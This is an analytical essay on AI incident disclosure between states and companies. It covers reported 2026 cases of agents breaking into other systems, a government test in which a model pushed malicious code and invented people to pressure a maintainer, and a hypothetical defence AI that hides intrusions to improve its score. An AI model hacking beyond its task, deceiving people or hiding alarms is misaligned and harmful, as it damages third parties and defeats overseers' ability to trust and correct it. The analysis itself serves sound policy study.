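Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published on 25 September, describes many previously unknown actions by the agents. Its eight contributors were also outsiders and used only public information. According to Cailianshe, OpenAI staff learned that their agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software, only after an outside safety group found the activity. Satellites cannot photograph a failed AI system as they can a wreck, but agents that operate on the internet leave traces on other people's servers.

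The case of a German programming wiki looks more like deliberate silence. OpenAI's agents allegedly took over the wiki in May and made more than 15,000 edits. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, citing Reuters, reports that company officials knew about it for weeks before it became public. Their reasons for staying silent are unknown, but they may have thought a dormant wiki was unimportant.

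### A government that had not noticed

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government emails released in November. On 10 September OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

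According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. The blog also cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September without mentioning the breach.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of finding evidence of an intrusion, but took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Hugging Face had already caught the intruder, while Australia had not noticed the breach. The Soviet Union was likewise open about the submarine K-219, which American aircraft could see, and silent about the submarine K-129. But the Medicare breach was also much smaller, and it was found during a review of billions of agent runs, so OpenAI may have been slow rather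 than secretive.

| Incident in 2026 | When OpenAI knew | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, May | Weeks before it became public | From outside researchers, through the press |
| Medicare portal, June | By 12 August | From the Australian government, by 24 September |
| Hugging Face, July | 20 July | From Hugging Face on 16 July, with OpenAI's role added on 21 July |

Australian officials also managed the timing of the disclosure. In emails, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and that the agent may have compromised three other government systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had read non-public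 files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records.

Publicity therefore revealed little that an enemy could use. It also gave the government an argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. Iran's foreign minister also publicized the attack on Natanz in 2021. Governments seem to find it easier to admit a breach when they can blame an outsider.

### A British test and no acknowledged Chinese case

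In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The incident became public in August, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In October the institute published its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and said that no harm had resulted. Anthropic published its assessment the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

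A government body has publicly analysed an AI mishap that it caused. But Britain lost no capability, and the institute could not have counted on keeping the mishap secret because the maintainer had already received the code and the messages.

No Chinese company or ministry appears to have acknowledged a comparable incident by early December 2026. Chinese developers may have had none, may not have noticed them, as OpenAI at first did not, or may have kept them quiet. The outsiders who exposed the American cases followed traces on services such as Hugging Face, and they might have missed agents that strayed onto Chinese services. Because the lack of disclosure has so many possible explanations, it is poor evidence of a bargaining motive.

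### Weaknesses in encryption

Late in 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic told the American government that they had discovered flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Officials publicly urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the unpublished discoveries concerned cryptography now in use and were separate from the results on newer methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

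The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. The companies issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

The public knows that the encryption flaws exist but lacks the details needed to exploit them. Governments cannot hide the flaws entirely, because thousands of banks, companies and agencies have to replace their encryption and need a reason to hurry. But any warning that reaches all of them also reaches China, whose researchers then know there are flaws to find.

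A warning reduces the risk if it shortens the switch enough to outweigh any increase in the rival's yearly chance of finding the flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that without a warning this chance is 10 per cent and the switch takes five years. The rival then has a 41 per cent chance of finding the flaw before the switch is complete. If a warning raises the yearly chance to 20 per cent but cuts the switch to two years, the overall chance falls to 36 per cent. If it raises the yearly chance to 30 per cent, with the same two-year switch, the overall chance rises to 51 per cent and silence is safer. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, which strengthens the case for a warning.

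This secrecy mostly looks like ordinary protection against attack. The flaws may not weaken the United States relative to China, since both countries probably use some of the same encryption. A government that knows the flaws might also be able to read its rivals' messages until they switch encryption. Keeping the details secret could protect that advantage as well as the government's own networks, and outsiders cannot tell which matters more.

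### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An incident channel is an agreed line for two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed such a channel to China for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that week.

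The two governments then published nearly matching texts, which ChinaTechNews quotes. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council announced one for "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the difference is probably only in wording. Both texts also promised another round of talks, "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

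Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. After these remarks, the incident channel was still as vague as it had been in September.

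The published texts leave open what counts as an incident, who must answer and how quickly, and whether a state should report failures that harm only itself. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the United States and China could do this without first trusting each other. Past lines of communication between them have worked badly. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

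Companies have no stated role in the channel, though they are likely to hear of many incidents before governments do. Suppose the agents in the July incident had attacked a Chinese platform. Chinese investigators would have found an OpenAI server name in their records and could have asked Washington about it on 16 July. American officials would have sincerely denied any attack. Four days later OpenAI would have known that the denial was wrong, but officials could have corrected it through the channel only if OpenAI had told the government at once and the message had reached someone who understood it. Australia's nine-day delay shows how easily such messages can be held up, even between friendly governments.

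### Why company incidents are a poor guide

None of the known incidents of 2026 disabled a state's defences. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped using the research model that had led it, but the company had never meant to release that prototype. The incidents therefore cannot show whether a government would hide the loss of a system it needed.

Lawsuits and customers also influence what a company discloses, whereas a defence ministry worries more about what an enemy will do next. Cailianshe reports that by September, fifteen American state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI also had customers to reassure, and in its July update it stressed that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack.

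OpenAI's admission revealed a strength as well as a weakness. Readers in Beijing learned that a leading American company had failed to notice its own agents attacking another firm, but also that those agents could break into a well-defended network. OpenAI itself wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". A rival might conclude that the United States was careless, but it would have little reason to think the country weak.

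### A state that stops trusting its cyber defences

Suppose, by contrast, that a state suffers a disabling mishap with an AI system that guards its military networks and power grid. The system looks for intruders, repairs faulty software and decides which alarms human analysts see. Engineers discover that it has been hiding some intrusions, because it learned in training that it scored better with fewer open alarms. They cannot tell how many it hid, so the government withdraws the system and goes back to older tools and human analysts.

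This weakens the state without making its rival more capable. How much it matters depends on the substitute. Hugging Face faced a small version of the problem in July, when the commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because the records were full of hacking commands. Tom's Hardware reported that these were Anthropic's Fable 5 and an older model. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that usually takes days.

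A state with a second, independent system could recover almost as easily, but a backup from the same family of models might share the fault. OpenAI shut down the whole family of models behind the July attack, along with others derived from it.

The setback would probably last longer than the repair, because the government would also have to be satisfied that the new version was honest. Tom's Hardware reports that in June American export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days, and Anthropic restored it after adding a single filter. Finding out why a system hid intrusions could take much longer. If a rival has a 5 per cent chance each day of noticing that the defences have changed, its chance of noticing is 14 per cent within three days, 60 per cent within 18 days and 95 per cent within 60.

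Outsiders could easily see the mishap if the state relied on a commercial model. Fable 5's customers, for example, knew at once that it was gone. A private copy on military computers could disappear without outsiders noticing, but power companies and allied governments that depended on it would need a warning, and one of them might reveal the loss. A rival that regularly probed the networks might also notice that attacks that used to fail now worked.

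The state would find it especially hard to know what its rival had seen, because it had withdrawn the system that monitored its networks for intruders. After a submarine accident, a navy can at least look for foreign ships and aircraft nearby. Here, the state would have to decide whether to bluff without knowing whether the rival was already inside its networks, perhaps reading the emails about the failure.

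The government would therefore have good reason to tell its rival nothing while engineers worked on the faulty system. The choice would be harder if the system had also struck back at a supposed intruder and hit a Chinese hospital or an American bank by mistake. The government would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Saying that it had switched the system off would be the most convincing proof, but would also reveal that the government's own networks were poorly guarded. It could instead say that the attack was unintended and had stopped, and leave out what it had done with the system.

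## Would a state hide the theft of an AI model by its rival

A state can hope that its rival has not noticed a failure in its AI defences, but it cannot hide the theft of an AI model from the rival that stole it, which knew about the theft first. Silence can still keep the thief from learning whether the victim has noticed, how it found out and what it will do. It can also hide the theft from voters, investors, allies and other states' spies.

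Treating "the thief" as a single actor is a simplification. If a company copied the model, its government may know few of the details, and if an intelligence service copied it, the service may not have told its own country's AI companies. A rival government can therefore learn something about its own side from an accusation.

### What changes when the victim notices

Suppose the victim would normally have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war with the thief, but the stolen model cuts this to 50 per cent. They are bargaining over a prize worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and the victim makes a final demand. Without the stolen model, the thief would accept a share as small as 0.3. With it, the thief would accept no less than 0.4.

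A victim that has not noticed the theft demands 0.7. The thief fights, and the victim can expect only 0.4 from the war, when it could have settled for 0.6. A victim that suspects a theft makes the same demand as long as it puts the chance of one below one-third. Neither victim is bluffing. The thief has the private information, and it is hiding a new strength.

Whether the thief wants to reveal that strength depends partly on which side makes the final demand. When the victim makes it, the thief gets 0.4 whether it fights or proves its strength and settles, so it gains nothing by revealing the theft. If the thief made the final demand, it could get 0.6 from a victim that knew about the theft but only 0.5 from one that did not. But an admission would also let the victim prepare, for example by strengthening its networks against the stolen model or deploying a better one sooner. A thief that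 fears this has the same reason to look weak as the strong states in Slantchev's model.

Now suppose the victim has noticed the theft and told nobody. It can avoid war by demanding 0.6, but a thief that expected it to demand 0.7 may guess why it is asking for less. The victim can use its secret knowledge more easily in peacetime, when it can quietly repair the damage. Suppose it builds defences that bring its chance of winning back to 60 per cent. The thief does not know this and still refuses anything below 0.4, so the victim can either fight for an expected 0.5 or settle for 0.6, the same settlement it could have reached without the defences. Keeping the defences secret would help it in a war, but it can get better terms only by showing the thief that the stolen model has lost its value, and the thief could then look for a way round the defences.

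If the victim tells the thief what it knows, both sides agree on the odds and settle at 0.6. An ambassador could do this in private. Unlike a state that reports an accident, the victim does not have to prove that the event happened, because the thief already knows. But a victim that only suspects a theft could claim to be certain and watch the reaction, which gives the thief a reason to deny everything.

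The rival would learn little more from a public announcement than from a private message. A public announcement is mostly meant for other people, and the reasons for making or avoiding one mostly concern them too.

### What the Farewell affair shows about secret knowledge

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, an officer in the part of the KGB that collected Western technology, began passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him that July. The roughly 4,000 documents showed what the Soviet Union had stolen from Western companies and laboratories and what it still wanted. They also identified more than 200 KGB officers who worked on technology theft, according to *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article published by the CIA and written by Gus Weiss, who was on Reagan's National Security Council staff.

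The United States did not protest. According to Weiss, it used the Soviet shopping list to supply goods and designs that looked genuine but would fail. He writes that faulty computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

A protest could have exposed Vetrov, and the deception would have failed if the KGB had known that anyone was watching. Neither reason for silence has much to do with bargaining. The timing fits the wish to protect a source, because the secrecy loosened after the French lost Vetrov, whom Soviet police arrested in early 1982 for a killing. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and Weiss says the United States and its allies broke up the rest of the network in 1984 and 1985.

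In this affair, the evidence that a government hid what it knew is stronger than the evidence that its deception did much harm. Weiss took part in the operation and had reason to be proud of it. The most famous claim, that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, comes from a memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force. Former Soviet officials have disputed it, and nobody has independently confirmed it.

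A hypothetical example shows how much a source can matter. Suppose a rival will attempt four more thefts over the next two years, and a source inside its intelligence service lets the victim stop half of them. If the victim stays silent about the first theft, two more will succeed. If it announces the theft, it deters one attempt but loses the source, so the other three succeed. But if the victim found the first theft in its own computer records, it can announce it without losing the source and still stop half of the three remaining attempts. Disclosure then leads to an average of 1.5 successful thefts, slightly fewer than the two under silence.

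### The distillation advisory of September 2026

American companies can detect distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, in their own customer records. In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

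The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in millions of exchanges with American models. They said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They called distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, and said the Chinese government "likely" knew of the campaigns.

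Some details in the agencies' account look careless. They said DeepSeek took data from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the American models to train later versions, but in that case the agencies' dates are wrong.

An Bo, an AI researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, also disputes the claim about the "core". He told Global Times that the public evidence shows Chinese companies getting more out of limited computing power through better engineering (环球时报, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*, 2026). A company could both distill a rival's model and improve its own engineering, and outsiders can't easily measure how much each contributed.

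China denied the charge the next day. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports, but that China's progress came from its own scientific strength. Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) quotes her asking Washington to honour the understandings between the two countries' leaders. The Commerce Ministry said the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and threatened to retaliate if the United States used distillation as an excuse to hold back Chinese AI companies.

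Chan (2026) noted in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that Presidents Trump and Xi were due to discuss AI later that month. Washington may have timed the accusation to have something to bargain with, or the agencies may have finished their work that week. No public evidence shows which. The summit went ahead despite the accusation, and a channel for AI incidents was announced there.

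The word "likely" may have helped. The agencies accused Beijing of knowing about the campaigns, a milder charge than ordering them. This let Trump meet Xi without first having to punish him and left Xi free to disown the companies.

### Why distillation is easier to admit than stolen weights

A company that admits its model weights were stolen reveals that someone got past its security and copied its most valuable asset. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, requires only the access that customers have, so a company can complain about it without telling other spies that they could break in. OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it in February 2026, according to 环球时报. After these accusations, the government had little left to hide by the time it spoke.

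Accusing China of distillation also makes it look weaker. If Chinese companies depend on American models, they should fall behind once American companies cut them off. The agencies encouraged this reading by calling DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the value of the distilled data. Announcing that China had stolen the weights of the best American model would make China look stronger, because everyone would learn that it now had a model just as good. Bargaining theory therefore gives Washington a reason to publicise distillation but keep quiet about stolen weights, at least towards countries that do not yet know about the theft.

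Disclosure also had practical uses. No single company can see a campaign spread across several, so the agencies urged companies to share what they find and called for a coordinated response that included allied countries. Other governments cannot help with a problem they have not heard about, and sanctions usually need a public justification. Publicity might also deter the companies named. Chan notes that Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have been winning customers in the United States, and some of those customers may not want to buy from a company the FBI has accused of malicious conduct.

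The agencies even publicly advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to customers they suspect of distillation, to make the copied data less useful. The planners of the Farewell deception would have kept this advice secret. Publishing it warns the Chinese companies to check what they collect, but it may also make them distrust good data. Altering responses works only while the copying continues. Once a thief has the weights, the victim cannot change the stolen copy and can mislead the thief only by leaving a faulty model for it to steal next time.

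Naming the companies also risked showing them which of their activities the Americans had missed. The agencies listed which American models each company had used and roughly when, and a company can compare that list with its own records.

### Spies inside the companies

Prosecutions have revealed more about individual thefts than any advisory has. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Google discovered the copying in late 2023, and prosecutors announced the first charges in March 2024. The files would have helped someone build a computer for training models, but they were not a model's weights.

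OpenAI briefly kept quiet about finding a hidden recorder. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says staff found the device in an executive conference room in San Francisco on about 30 September 2026. FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and the government made the case public on 13 October.

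An early announcement might have let the suspect escape. Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). Prosecutors say he was messaging a member of the Saudi royal family as late as 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the recorder. The royal had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. If Alfozan did not know about the discovery, the delay gave investigators time to watch him, though the public record does not show whether they did so.

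The link to the Saudi government is still an allegation. Prosecutors say that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). They also accuse him of photographing confidential files and uploading others to the online storage service Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). A judge first kept him in jail, but he was out on bond by late November, and his lawyer said he "looks forward" to defending the case (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

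Prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Economic espionage carries a longer sentence, but they would have had to prove that he intended or knew that his actions would benefit a foreign government. The lesser charge lets the American government punish the act without proving in court who was behind it. Prosecutors may also simply have chosen the charge they could support quickly.

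OpenAI used the conference room to discuss its technical progress and its dealings with governments. A rival with recordings of such meetings could learn whether the company had noticed other thefts and what it planned to do about them. A victim may therefore be wrong to believe it has kept its knowledge of a theft secret.

Officials used the arrest to praise the FBI and to argue that winning the AI race was a matter of national security. They could be open about the case partly because they had caught someone. A trial needs a defendant within reach, so employees in California are more likely to be tried than hackers abroad. The known cases therefore probably overstate insiders' share of the threat.

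Companies can also keep thefts from their own governments. Early in 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. The executives reportedly kept quiet because the hacker had taken no customer data and they thought he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but they made that judgement without consulting the FBI, which investigates foreign spying.

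### If a state stole the weights

As of early December 2026, no company or government seems to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model, though there is much better evidence that a state could steal them.

In July former American officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the country's agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a December report by the Financial Times on security reviews of the two companies. According to that report, both were at or just below the third of five security levels that RAND has defined for protecting model weights. A company at the third level can keep out criminals, but not skilled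 hackers who work for a government.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic had written that neither its own safeguards nor those of any other leading developer covered the most sophisticated state attackers.

With defences this weak, the lack of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that some state had stolen a leading model's weights, a 40 per cent chance that the victim would have noticed such a theft, and a 30 per cent chance that a noticed theft would be public by now. A theft would then have had only a 12 per cent chance of becoming public, so hearing of none lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to about 18. These figures are guesses, but the estimate will fall only slightly unless victims usually both notice thefts and announce them.

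The fear of alerting other thieves is a weaker reason for silence than it seems, because any intelligence service can already read about the companies' poor security, for instance in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026). But a victim that admitted a theft would reveal that someone had succeeded, and perhaps at which company. That could persuade a cautious government that an attempt was worth the risk, so the victim would want to fix the vulnerability before disclosing the theft.

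Pressure to retaliate is a stronger reason to hide the theft. If the president announced that China had stolen the best American model, Congress would demand a stronger response than a cybersecurity advisory. China threatened countermeasures over distillation alone, according to the headline of *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). A president who wanted to protect a summit or a trade truce might prefer to complain in private. China would probably not object to the silence, and the two governments could keep the secret together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Soviet pilots in Korea.

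Companies would also worry about investors, who would want to know that a competitor now had a model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule that gives listed companies four business days to report a cyberattack once they decide that it matters to investors. The attorney general can postpone the report if it would seriously endanger national security. A listed company that wanted to hide a theft for longer would need the government's help, or would have to persuade itself that the theft did not matter to investors. A company with no publicly traded shares has more freedom to hide a theft.

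A state would most want to disclose a theft when other companies were about to lose their models in the same way. It could warn them privately first, but each company or ally it told would make a leak more likely. The state therefore often has to decide how long to wait before going public and whom to tell in the meantime. In the known cases, American victims and prosecutors waited between two weeks and several months when they had a suspect to investigate. They would probably wait longer if a foreign agent's life depended on secrecy.

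The United States is more exposed to this kind of theft than China is, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. If an unpublished Chinese military model were stolen, Beijing would have most of the same reasons as Washington to keep quiet, and it would face less pressure from courts, shareholders and the press to disclose the theft.

If a state stole a model's weights and sold access to the model, the victim's engineers might recognise their own model from its answers. The state could avoid this by using the model only for research or hacking, on computers that outsiders never see. The victim would then have to look for indirect signs, such as a rival laboratory that suddenly improved without training a larger model. Better engineering or distillation could produce the same signs, so a government could suspect a theft for months without being able to confirm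 it.
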